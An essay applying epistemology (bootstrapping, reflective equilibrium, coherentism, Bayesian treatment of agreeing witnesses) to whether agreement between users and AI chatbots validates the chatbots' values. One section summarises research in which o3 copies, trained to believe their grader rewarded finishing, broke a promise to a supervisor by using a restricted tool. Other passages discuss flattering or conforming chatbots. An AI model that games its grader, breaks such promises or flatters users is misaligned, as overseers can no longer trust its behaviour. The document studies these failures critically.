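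### The driver who never looked in the tank

Jonathan Vogel sharpened the problem in 2000 with a story about a driver named Roxanne, whose petrol gauge works well, though she has never checked it. Each day she reads the gauge and believes what it shows without looking in the tank. If it reads full, she notes that the gauge reads full and the tank is full, so the two agree. After many days, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

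Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge and generalising from many cases are all reliable, so reliabilism seems to count her conclusion as justified. Vogel thought this was absurd. Nobody in the story doubts the gauge, so the problem can't just be that her argument wouldn't persuade a doubter.

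Stewart Cohen showed that the problem affects any theory, not just reliabilism, that lets a source provide knowledge before the person knows that the source is reliable. James Van Cleve pointed out that coherentism, which seems to escape the problem, changes only the timing of the knowledge. On a holistic view, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank and her belief about the gauge become justified together, once they fit well enough. But she still takes the same steps, and she ends up with a more coherent set of beliefs than she started with.

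This is a serious objection to the coherentist reply. A user might find the chatbot's advice good each time they read it, and conclude that the chatbot gives good advice. Their beliefs now fit together better, but they have no independent check on the chatbot, just as Roxanne had none when she used her gas gauge's own readings to conclude that it was reliable.

One response would be to require people to establish a source's reliability on other grounds before they learn anything from it. If they had to do this for every source, they would soon run out of other grounds, and nobody would know anything. Van Cleve argued that any theory immune to bootstrapping leads to scepticism of this sort. But people can apply the requirement to a petrol gauge, which they can check with a dipstick, without applying it to their eyesight. They can also apply it to a chatbot, as long as other checks exist. Douven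 and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, also reject a blanket ban on bootstrapping, and argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block Vogel's argument.

### Could the check have come out negative?

A good candidate for such a restriction comes from Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, who starts from the old idea that an investigation which can't undermine a conclusion can't support it either. He describes a "no-lose investigation" of some claim, which meets three conditions:

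- The investigator starts without justification for the claim.
- The investigator knows in advance that the investigation won't justify them in thinking the claim false.
- The investigator knows in advance that, if the claim is true, they will end up justified in believing it.

Titelbaum argues that, apart from a few special cases such as memory loss, no correct theory of justification allows all three. Roxanne can meet the first two. She knows that whatever the gauge shows, she will conclude that it matches the tank. So her readings can't justify her in believing that the gauge is reliable, even though it is.

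His other example is a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and to make up convincing ones if he doesn't. The jester's stories happen to be true, but the king learns nothing about the jester's love life from them, because his order guaranteed him similar stories either way.

Suppose the developer of our chatbot asks 200 people who have used it for a year to grade its advice about ageing parents, and 180 of them approve. The developer's conclusions should depend on how those people would have graded worse advice. To find out, it could mix in altered answers without telling the raters which ones they are. Some would include invented care-home fees, some would tell the user to cut off a father who has nobody else, and some would be accurate and kind but favour the adult child even more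 than the chatbot usually does.

Suppose the raters reject nearly all the invented fees and cruel advice, but approve the answers with the stronger lean as often as the ordinary ones. Their approval is then decent evidence that the chatbot doesn't invent fees or recommend cruelty, since they would probably have noticed, but very poor evidence that the lean is acceptable. So the same raters can validate the chatbot in some respects and not in others, and a single approval rate of 90% would not show the difference.

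The developer doesn't know that a stronger lean is worse, so it should also plant answers that lean toward the parent, and give the whole set to people who have never used the chatbot. If users accept every degree of lean toward the child and mark down any lean toward the parent, while non-users don't, the chatbot has probably changed what the users will accept. That would show that the users' approval can't settle whether a stronger lean is worse, though it wouldn't prove the non-users right, since the users may have learned something.

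Titelbaum's definition of a no-lose investigation depends on what the investigator knows in advance, so a developer who doesn't realise that the chatbot has affected the raters isn't running one. The developer's confidence in the ratings might even be reasonable. Once the developer finds out, the same ratings are much weaker evidence.

Checking for consistency, the coherentist's most natural test, catches random errors better than systematic ones. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how people would find out that their eyesight was unreliable. They would soon notice random failures, which would produce a mass of conflicting beliefs, but they might never notice if their eyesight failed in the same way every time. Similarly, a chatbot whose advice always leans the same way will not contradict itself as an erratic one would.

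### Theories that lean on what they are meant to support

A similar worry about wide reflective equilibrium led Norman Daniels to require that background theories have some support of their own. Knight's article on reflective equilibrium in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Someone judges that no one should be very badly off and adopts a principle of justice that requires this. They then look for deeper support and find two theories that together imply the principle. One is luck egalitarianism, the view that no one should be badly off except through their own genuine choices. The other is hard determinism, here the view that no one is responsible for their choices. If hard determinism is true, nobody's misfortune is their own doing, so luck egalitarianism implies that no one should be badly off at all.

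But the person accepts hard determinism only because they judge that no one should be very badly off. Luck egalitarianism alone doesn't support the principle, because it allows people to end up very badly off through their own choices. The two theories therefore add no support to the principle.

Daniels's independence constraint rules this out by requiring grounds that are "to some degree independent" of the judgments behind the principle. In practice, people can't use the same judgment to support both the principle and the background theory.

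D. W. Haslett objected that this constraint encourages people to hold some judgments back and bring them in later as apparently independent support. Knight replies that a judgment that supports the principle already counts as support even if someone holds it back, so it can't be used again. Michael DePaul thought the constraint was unnecessary, because anyone who invented background beliefs to suit their moral judgments wouldn't be following the method. But a principle may also match someone's judgments by accident, without capturing what makes them true, just as a scientific generalisation may happen to fit the observations so far. DePaul answered that people could expose such coincidences by looking at more cases, and Margaret Holmgren suggested combining the two approaches.

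In *Metoda refleksyjnej równowagi. Część II*, Szutta (2013) criticises the constraint on different grounds, though he defends reflective equilibrium in general. He thinks the division of judgments is artificial and cripples a moral theory by basing it on only some of them. He adds that any background theory relevant to ethics will depend heavily on our moral judgments. This is a good reason not to demand complete separation, but Daniels asked only for some separation.

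Suppose a user comes to believe, from talking to the chatbot, that parents are happier when their children put their own lives first, because resentful children make poor company. This background theory supports the principle that adult children may put themselves first, and the principle supports a favourable verdict on the chatbot.

Read literally, the independence constraint might not rule this out. The user didn't infer the theory from their moral judgments, as the person in Knight's example inferred determinism. The judgments and the theory agree because the user got both, separately, from the same chatbot. To cover AI, we would have to extend the constraint so that a background theory adds no support if both it and the judgments rest only on the testimony of the system being judged.

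Learning a theory from an AI system needn't disqualify the theory, though. If the chatbot had directed the user to a survey of elderly parents, and the survey held up under careful reading, the theory would have support that didn't depend on the chatbot's word. A rough test is to set aside everything the user believes only because the chatbot said it, and see what support the theory still has. The test isn't perfect, since a chatbot can mention only the surveys that fit its leanings, and somebody would have to look for the others.

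DePaul's objection is much weaker here because the user hasn't contrived anything and may not even remember where the theory came from. Looking at more cases will also help less if the chatbot has given advice on those too.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when people mistake their own opinions, repeated back to them, for new evidence. One AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number, μ. In every round, each makes a private observation, which equals μ plus random noise. Each has a private belief, which is the average of their own observations, and an aggregate belief, which combines the private belief with what they hear. Others can see only the aggregate belief. Users hear only from the AI, and the AI hears from every user.

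Two weights describe trust. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. At a weight of 1, someone takes the other's stated confidence at face value, and at 0.1 they count only a tenth of it. If p is the confidence that comes from private observations alone, confidence changes in each round as follows:

AI's new confidence = p + (N − 1) × λ₁ × each user's previous confidence

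user's new confidence = p + λ₂ × AI's previous confidence

Confidence here means precision, or one divided by the variance. The new aggregate belief is an average of the private belief and the reports, weighted by these amounts.

The user mistakenly treats the AI's belief as independent evidence, although the AI formed it partly from the user's earlier beliefs. The AI then learns from the user's inflated confidence and passes it back. Qiu and colleagues think this resembles real life, because developers treat people's ratings as independent of the model, and users often see a chatbot as an objective third party.

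Suppose every user's confidence rises by 1. The AI's confidence then rises by (N − 1)λ₁, and when the users hear from the AI, their confidence rises again by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, these increases shrink with each round of exchange. If it is above 1, they grow exponentially, while the confidence that comes from actual observations grows only in proportion to time, so new observations soon have almost no effect.

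With 100 users and one AI, N is 101. If both weights are 0.08, the product is 100 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64. The extra confidence shrinks to 0.64 of its original size after one trip, 0.41 after two and 0.26 after three, and beliefs converge on the truth. If both weights are 0.12, the product is 1.44, so the extra confidence grows to about 38 times its original size after ten trips, and the group locks in an error. Everyone in both groups discounts what they hear by roughly 90%, so nobody is especially gullible.

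According to the theorem, beliefs reach the true value with probability 1 when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and with probability 0 when it is greater. The paper states this result for the private belief, but that must be a slip, because a private belief averages independent observations and so approaches the truth whatever the weights are. The proof in the appendix concerns the aggregate belief. The researchers also simulated the model 15 times at each of three values of the product. At 0.9 the groups converged on the truth, at 1.0 they moved toward it but became overconfident, and at 1.1 every group settled on a false value.

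The theorem doesn't specify the size of the error, which can be tiny. With both weights at 0.12, the equations imply that the group settles permanently on an average dominated by the first ten or so rounds of observations. Because that average pools observations from 101 sources, its error would typically be only about 4% of the error in a single observation. The more serious problem is that the group can no longer learn. If the first version of the AI started with a bias, that bias would persist in the group above the threshold instead of fading as it would below it.

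Qiu and colleagues caution against assuming that a chatbot with millions of users must be far above the threshold, because people give less weight to each opinion as a group grows. It also matters whether the AI adds up its users' confidence or averages it. If it averages, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂, so the group locks in an error only if users trust the AI's belief more than their own evidence. For one person with a personal assistant, N is 2 and the product is λ₁λ₂, so lock-in requires at least one of them to trust the other's belief more than its own evidence, as an assistant trained to flatter might.

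The model is harder to apply to values because it assumes there is a true value to find. Many philosophers deny this for morality, and Rawls said that reflective equilibrium does not presuppose objective moral truths. If there are none, a group can't lock in a moral error, although it can still stop responding to new experience. The model fits better with the factual questions that values depend on, such as how lonely ageing parents are.

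It also assumes that AI doesn't affect anyone's private observations. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, people's answers drifted toward the network's even before they saw its answer on that trial. If the same happens with moral reactions, the private evidence will itself be biased. Low trust would then keep confidence from spiralling, but the group would still converge on the biased value.

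The simulation with 100 artificial users and an artificial authority is less informative than the equations. The opinions came from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and concerned topics such as population decline and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court. On the Ginsburg question, opinions began in two opposing clusters and after 200 rounds had gathered around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One printed exchange shows double counting. A simulated user who held that Ginsburg's choice was selfish learned that the authority held the same view. The user called this confirmation, although the view was already among the group's opinions, and moved to the stronger claim that Ginsburg had failed her ideals.

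However, the instructions told the users that the authority had expertise and required them to take an unambiguous stance, which may explain some of the movement toward extremes. The users also received no new evidence, so the simulation can't show whether such evidence would have moved them back from the extremes. The researchers want future simulations to include it.

### Marks of a virtuous loop

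Developers or outside researchers could run some tests on a real loop between people and an AI system. The simplest is to see whether **the check can reject bad answers**. They could plant answers with known faults and measure how often people reject each kind. Developers could publish these rejection rates alongside the approval rate, and commit in advance to a result that would make them withdraw or retrain a model.

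In a virtuous loop, people count shared evidence only once. A developer could ask users for their views before they consult the chatbot, and train on those answers instead of the ones they give afterwards. In the model, this would remove the threshold. If the AI learned only from private beliefs, its influence on users would not feed back into its training, and no amount of trust would lock in an error. In practice, earlier conversations will have affected users' views, so the developer would also need answers from people who have used the chatbot very little. The evidential weight of a thousand agreeing ratings from people who have all read the same advice is a question about probability.

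It also matters whether **new input keeps arriving**. Haslett argued that science moves in a spiral instead of a circle, because a theory built on some observations goes on to predict others. As Szutta replies, moral theories aim to evaluate actions, not to predict events. Still, a moral principle commits people to verdicts on cases they haven't yet considered, and those verdicts can surprise them, as can the consequences of acting on the principle. Researchers could present users with new cases and contrary evidence at intervals over several years and measure how much these change their minds. Some decline is healthy, because people who already know a lot should change their minds less. A much faster decline would suggest that repetition was making people more confident.

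Finally, **people must be able to correct either side**, as they can in Goodman's circle. Qiu and colleagues note that current alignment methods treat human feedback as an oracle that AI can't influence, which leaves no way to record that the feedback was wrong. A developer could log disagreements between the chatbot and its users and record which side changed its position. If one side nearly always gave way, that would be a warning sign. An even split wouldn't be enough to show that the loop was healthy, because a chatbot could produce one by conceding every second argument, so the log would also need to include the reason for each change.

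## How much does agreement between people and AI prove?

Suppose a thousand users approve of the chatbot's advice about ageing parents, and AI systems from three other companies approve of it too. Their agreement could be overwhelming evidence that the advice is good, or almost no evidence at all. It depends on how much more likely each source is to approve of good advice than bad, and on whether the sources judge the advice independently. Philosophers worked out how these two factors combine by thinking about witnesses to a crime.

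### Witnesses who tell the same story

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis introduced the example in 1946. In it, several rather unreliable witnesses separately tell the same detailed story. One report would do little to confirm the story. But a witness who was lying or mistaken could have told any of a huge number of stories, so several such witnesses would be very unlikely to tell the same false one by chance. Lewis compared this to drawing marbles from a very large lot and getting the single white one each time.

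Lewis thought the argument worked only if each report had some initial credibility. He wrote that no amount of agreement between memories would make them credible if they carried no initial presumption of truth, which makes him a weak foundationalist. BonJour disagreed in 1985. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, quotes his claim that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", provided the witnesses are genuinely independent. If BonJour was right, someone could concede that neither the users' judgment nor the chatbot's has any credibility of its own, and still validate the advice by pointing out that they independently agree on it.

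He was wrong, at least when his claim is stated in the usual way in terms of probability. Michael Huemer proved this in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the dispute as being about whether three conditions can hold together. Let A be the claim that some value is right, E₁ the fact that one source endorses it, and E₂ the fact that a second source does. P(A | E₁) means the probability of A given E₁.

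- Conditional independence: P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A).
- No initial credibility: P(A | E₁) = P(A), and P(A | E₂) = P(A).
- Support from coherence: P(A | E₁, E₂) > P(A).

The two endorsements can be correlated and still be conditionally independent, as long as they are correlated only because both sources respond to the facts. In Poston's example, a son and daughter each report a leak in the bathroom. The son's report raises the probability that the daughter will report a leak, because it raises the probability that there is one. But once their father knows there is a leak, the son's report gives him no further evidence about whether the daughter will report it.

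If a source's endorsement doesn't change the probability that a value is right, the source must be just as likely to endorse the value when it is wrong as when it is right. Suppose two sources each endorse the value half the time, whether or not it is right. If they are conditionally independent, the probability that both endorse it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in either case, so their agreement doesn't change the probability that the value is right. A hundred such sources would be very unlikely to all endorse the value, but equally unlikely in either case, so their agreement wouldn't change the probability either.

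Even a little credibility in each source changes this. If each source endorses a right value with probability 0.51 and a wrong one with probability 0.49, a hundred independent endorsements raise the probability that a value is right from 50% to about 98%. So Lewis's argument is very strong when its conditions hold. But the credibility has to come from something other than the agreement, and whether moral judgments shaped by AI still have any is a separate question. Even if they do, independent endorsements are hard to find.

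### When one source copies the other

Suppose someone gives a value an even chance of being right before consulting any sources. Each source endorses the value with probability 0.7 if the value is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. One endorsement raises the probability that the value is right to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.70. Two independent endorsements have probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the value is right and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it is wrong, so they raise the probability that it is right to 0.49 / 0.58, or about 0.845.

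Now suppose the second source repeats the first one's verdict 80% of the time and judges for itself otherwise. If the value is right, the first source endorses it with probability 0.7, and the second then follows with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94, so both endorse it with probability 0.658. If the value is wrong, both endorse it with probability 0.3 × 0.86 = 0.258. The two endorsements together therefore raise the probability that the value is right only to 0.658 / (0.658 + 0.258), or about 0.718. The second endorsement adds less than two percentage points, but someone unaware of the copying would credit it with more than fourteen.

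A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what this does to larger groups. If n sources have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent sources. The copying in the example amounts to a correlation of 0.8, so the two sources count as about 1.1. A hundred sources correlated at 0.5 count as about two. Even a correlation of 0.05, which few people would notice, reduces a hundred sources to 17. Adding more of the same doesn't help much, because the total can never exceed 1/r. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows this for a person who asks one model the same question repeatedly. Ten answers were worth between one and two independent ones, and for the most consistent model another ten raised the total from 1.116 to 1.123.

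The formula describes how much an average stabilizes as sources are added. It doesn't give the probability that a majority is right, which also depends on how accurate the sources are and which errors they share.

### How people and AI come to share errors

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, most of it written by people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied how this affects forecasting, using questions from the prediction website Metaculus. Human forecasters' errors before the release of ChatGPT varied across subjects in much the same way as the later errors of three language models (a correlation of 0.87, though based on only five subject areas). Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases. After ChatGPT's release, the forecasters' predictions did not detectably move toward the models' beyond what new evidence explained, although the test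 would have missed a small effect.

People who have never used a chatbot are free of its influence, but using them as a check on people who have is complicated by their own influence on the chatbot. If its answers match their view that adult children owe their parents little, the reason could be that it learned from millions of people who thought so.

Training a model on human ratings ties its judgments much more closely to people's, since it will tend to agree with its raters whether or not they are right. Users can also take their views from the model, and over repeated rounds the two influences can amplify each other. People can even influence a model within one conversation, since models tend to conform to answers they are shown. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that small models conform most readily.

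A model can also agree with people because it has learned to do whatever scores well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that is trying to do what they want, so we can't tell the two apart by their good behaviour.

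The researchers got around this by training two copies of the same model on invented documents that changed what they believed about their graders. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but that they couldn't finish without using it.

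In a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from one training run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. Someone who had watched only the more honest copy of the late version might well have concluded that it valued honesty.

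That training run included no safety training, so these figures don't describe a model that the public used. The trend is still worrying, because developers are doing more and more of this kind of training. *Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation with a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Each task has its own tricks, but working out what the grader rewards helps on every task. If the graders tend to side with the adult child, a reward-seeking model will agree with them whether or not they are right, so its agreement adds almost no evidence beyond their own judgment.

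### Asking several AI systems

Someone who distrusts one company's chatbot might look for a consensus among several companies' systems. Accurate systems will often agree because they are right, so researchers look at whether they also agree when they are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

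Majority voting among models doesn't remove errors like these. In a test of 15 models on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but counting votes could not identify which one.

Other researchers have used the formula for effective numbers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. The table gives their main results and Spiro's. For Spiro's, I applied the formula to the published correlation.

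| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small models, each prompted in two ways (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Three companies' models, forecasting (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

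By comparison, Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies. Each was right on more than 90% of one set of comparisons, but the models shared their remaining errors. Adding small models brought in more independent information but didn't always improve the verdicts, because the small models were also wrong more often.

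Agreement between models can still help detect bad reasoning, and *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that it can do so better than models trained for that job. The paper's panel of models was unanimous and wrong on only six of 198 science questions, and four of those were real errors by the paper's count. In each of the four, the models had relied on the same convention or assumption, such as reporting a quantity of heat per mole. Consensus is therefore a good way to catch slips, but it can't expose an assumption that every model has learned.

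A bias about what children owe their parents is much more like a shared assumption than a random mistake. Nobody has a set of correct answers about values, so researchers can measure only how alike the models are. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models a questionnaire about values and found correlations above 0.85 between nearly all of them, while 47 people varied widely. The average model and the average person correlated at 0.91. The models learned from human text and human ratings, so we would expect a similar result even if the average person were badly mistaken.

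### More coherent but less likely

In these examples the sources all endorse the same claim. Coherentists usually have in mind different claims that support one another, such as a view about duty, a view about what makes parents happy, and a verdict on the chatbot. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) prove in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that, on any measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of the claims, a more coherent set is not always likelier to be true, even when independent and credible sources back each claim and other things are equal.

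The example compares two sets of three claims, with a separate source reporting each claim. At a reliability of 0.9, a source is ten times as likely to report its claim if the claim is true as if it is false. At 0.5, it is only twice as likely. The first four columns of numbers give the probabilities before any source reports, and the last two give the probability that all three claims are true once all three sources have reported.

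| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | Reliability 0.9 | Reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Set 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

When sources are reliable, the main danger is that exactly one of them is wrong, and set 1 is more vulnerable to that. When sources are weak, two could easily be wrong together, which makes set 2 less likely to be true. So a measure that ranks set 1 as more coherent favors the set that is less likely to be true when sources are reliable, and a measure that ranks set 2 higher does the same when they are weak. Both sets start with the same 5% chance of being entirely true, so the difference doesn't come from their initial plausibility.

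Olsson proved a similar theorem for two witnesses who report the same thing, allowing estimates of their reliability to change as the reports come in. He showed that any measure that gives different degrees of coherence to different cases of such agreement will sometimes rate a less probable case as more coherent.

A developer therefore can't be sure that users' values, their other beliefs and the chatbot's conduct are more likely to be right when they become more coherent. This would be true even if the sources were independent, which they aren't. But the theorems still allow coherence to be a rough guide to probability. In the example, the two sets never differ by more than four percentage points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost every established measure of coherence, the more coherent set was usually the more probable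 one.

### Replies on behalf of coherence

Huemer later decided that he had not refuted coherentism after all. In a summary of his 2011 paper, *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he argues that coherentists can replace conditional independence with a weaker condition:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, not A)

Once the first source has endorsed the value, the second must be more likely to endorse it if it is right than if it is wrong. This condition still excludes a source that merely copies, and it is compatible with the other two conditions. But it oddly allows a value to gain support when neither source endorses it. Suppose each source endorses the value half the time whether or not it is right, and both endorse it 40% of the time if it is right and 20% if it is wrong. Their agreement then raises the probability that the value is right from 50% to 67%. But neither source endorses the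 value 40% of the time if it is right and 20% if it is wrong, so the absence of any endorsement also raises the probability to 67%.

Huemer avoids this odd consequence by reinterpreting what it means for a source to lack credibility. On the new reading, one source's endorsement of a value counts for nothing if the other source does not endorse it. But if the endorsement counts in favour when the other source agrees, it must count slightly in favour before anyone knows what the other source did. This gives up much of what BonJour wanted, and a weak foundationalist could accept all of it. Huemer himself still finds coherentism implausible.

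Poston accepts the theorem but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. One night he saw a curious shadow in his small son's bedroom and dismissed it. His son later said something like "snake", and a few days after that his daughter said it too. None of these events meant anything to him until he put them together. He then searched the room and found a snake. Poston concludes that people may need to notice that reports fit together before they can see that each one is evidence.

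This describes well how people come to notice things. Each user of the chatbot might have a slight misgiving about how things are going with their parents, and take it seriously only after learning that many others share it. But each report still needs its own connection to the facts. If Poston's daughter had just been repeating her brother's word, her report would have added very little.

Critics of the impossibility theorems mostly question their assumptions. Huemer's 2006 review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence* points out that one witness repeating an unlikely story adds no support for it, while several witnesses telling it independently add a lot. The claims are the same in both cases, so coherence seems to depend partly on where reports come from. This may rescue coherentism from the theorems, but it makes it harder to validate AI by its agreement with its users, because a user who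 repeats what a chatbot told them is almost the same witness speaking twice.

Huemer also suggests holding more factors equal when comparing two sets of claims, including how probable each claim was on its own. But a defender who keeps adding such conditions risks making coherence a guide to truth by definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Bovens and Hartmann instead give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. Others propose that coherence is evidence that the sources are reliable, rather than that the claims are true. *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* develops this idea, but one of the idea's defenders, Stefan Schubert, later proved that no measure of coherence indicates reliability in every case.

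Despite his criticism, Olsson thinks that *incoherence* is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs. This is true even when the beliefs were not formed independently. If the chatbot tells children that they owe their parents nothing and tells parents that their children owe them daily care, at least one piece of advice is wrong, regardless of how the chatbot arrived at it.

### Making agreement informative

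Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of trusted examples before counting their votes, to learn how accurate they are and which mistakes they share. A developer could do this with the planted faults it uses to test raters. If users and models from other companies all miss the same invented care-home fees, their agreement about fees is weak evidence. The results may not apply to moral leanings. Nobody can supply trusted answers about those, so the developer has to rely on choosing sources with different histories. Elderly parents who have never used a chatbot would give a better second opinion than another model trained on similar ratings, especially if they gave their views before seeing anyone else's.

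To test for reward-seeking, developers could use Højmark and colleagues' method of changing what a model believes its grader wants. If the model still endorses a value when it believes the grader dislikes that value, a wish to please the grader can't explain the endorsement. The same reasoning applies to any known bias. If a chatbot that usually favours the adult child tells a daughter to visit her father more often, that bias doesn't explain the advice.

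Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. If the second source copies the first 80% of the time, its agreement raises the probability only from 0.70 to 0.718. But if it rejects a value that the first source endorsed, the probability falls to 0.50, as far as it would if the two were fully independent. The second source never disagrees while it is copying, so a disagreement must come from its own judgment. Such disagreements are rare, occurring about 8% of the time after a first endorsement.

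A flattering chatbot shows the same imbalance. Suppose it endorses a user's values 95% of the time when they are right and 85% of the time when they are wrong. If the values start with a 50% chance of being right, its endorsement raises that chance to only 53%, while an objection lowers it to 25%. Training the chatbot to object less often may therefore please users but deprive them of its most useful feedback.

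These figures hold only if an objection reflects some judgment about the value. A model may instead object at random, or because someone has instructed it to challenge common opinions. To find out, a developer could ask the same question in several ways, without saying which answer the user prefers, and see whether the model still objects and whether it gives the same reasons.

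## Could people and AI drift together into coherent but mistaken values?

Suppose the people of two islands have each lived with their own AI systems for thirty years. On East Island, the chatbots advise adult children to put their own lives first. Parents there agree, and the law excuses children from supporting them. On West Island, the chatbots advise adult children to put their parents first, and everyone there agrees. People on each island can defend their view against the usual objections and reconcile it with their other beliefs, and their chatbots almost never disagree with them.

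Philosophers call this the alternative systems objection to coherentism. Many incompatible systems can be equally coherent, so coherence can't show which of them is right. For the objection to work, the two outlooks must really conflict. If East Island had good pensions and care homes and West Island had neither, both could be right about their own circumstances. So suppose life on the islands is otherwise alike. East Islanders say a daughter may take a job abroad even though her father is frail, and West Islanders say she may not. A visitor who looked for contradictions within either island's beliefs would find none, so they couldn't tell which island had gone wrong.

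The isolation objection, that a coherent system might have no contact with anything outside itself, is a separate problem, because both islands could have plenty of contact with the world and still disagree about the daughter.

### Several equilibria, or a bad one?

Whether people and AI could have settled on other coherent values is a separate question from whether the values they did settle on are mistaken. East Islanders could still be wrong if West Island had never existed and no other equilibrium were possible, and their values may be the right ones even if a hundred equilibria are possible.

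Rival views do limit how confident people can be. Two contradictory views can't both be true, so someone who thinks them equally well supported can't consistently give either one more than a 50% chance. With five incompatible views, the limit is 20%. These limits apply only where the views conflict. Both islands condemn cruelty to old people, so neither gives the other a reason to doubt that judgment.

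How each island came to its view also matters. Suppose East Islanders discover that their developer's first raters were mostly students, that West Island's were mostly retired, and that the islands' histories were otherwise much the same. Each island would probably have held the other's view if the recruiters had advertised somewhere else. The age of some raters thirty years ago has no bearing on what children owe their parents, so the discovery gives East Islanders a good reason to doubt their view. It is a much better reason than the mere possibility that a coherent society could disagree, because that is possible for almost any belief.

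### A formula for reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have mostly described reflective equilibrium in metaphors, which makes it hard to say how easily small differences could send two societies in different directions. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a model that a computer can run. In the model, a person faces N yes-or-no questions, and fixed logical connections link some of the answers. The person's commitments, C, are the answers they accept. Their theory, T, is a set of principles that implies some of the answers, and C₀ is the set of commitments they started with. Every combination of commitments and theory gets a score:

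Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A × A(C, T) + α_S × S(T) + α_F × F(C | C₀)

The three α terms are weights that add up to 1. The other terms measure three things a person might want from a moral outlook:

- **Account (A)** is how well the theory fits the commitments. It equals 1 − (D/N)². D goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each answer that the theory implies but the person hasn't accepted.
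- **Systematicity (S)** is how much the theory implies with few principles. It equals 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of answers implied)², where the principles themselves count among the answers.
- **Faithfulness (F)** is how much of the starting point survives. It equals 1 − (number of initial commitments dropped or denied / N)².

The person first picks the theory that scores best given their commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends.

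One of their examples has seven questions, two of them about rival principles. The questions are represented only by symbols, but they could be about a daughter and her frail father. The daughter starts with a view on five of the seven questions, and in the model, two outcomes tie for best.

| Judgment | At the start | "Children first" | "Parents first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She may have a career of her own | Yes | Yes | No view |
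| She may take a job abroad | Yes | Yes | No |
| She may refuse a demand that would harm them both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She should pay for his care | Yes | No | Yes |
| She should phone him every week | Yes | No view | Yes |

Beisbart and colleagues set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. Each outcome has a single principle that fits the final commitments exactly, so account and systematicity are both 1. Each gives up two of the five initial judgments, so faithfulness is 1 − (2/7)², or about 0.918. Both outcomes therefore score 0.35 + 0.55 + 0.0918, or about 0.992.

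Which one the daughter reaches depends on the first step, where two theories tie and the computer picks one at random. Two people could start with the same judgments, reason by the same rules, and end up contradicting each other about the job abroad and the cost of care. An adviser who leans slightly toward one theory could easily break the tie instead, and even the small effect of one ordinary exchange with a chatbot would be enough.

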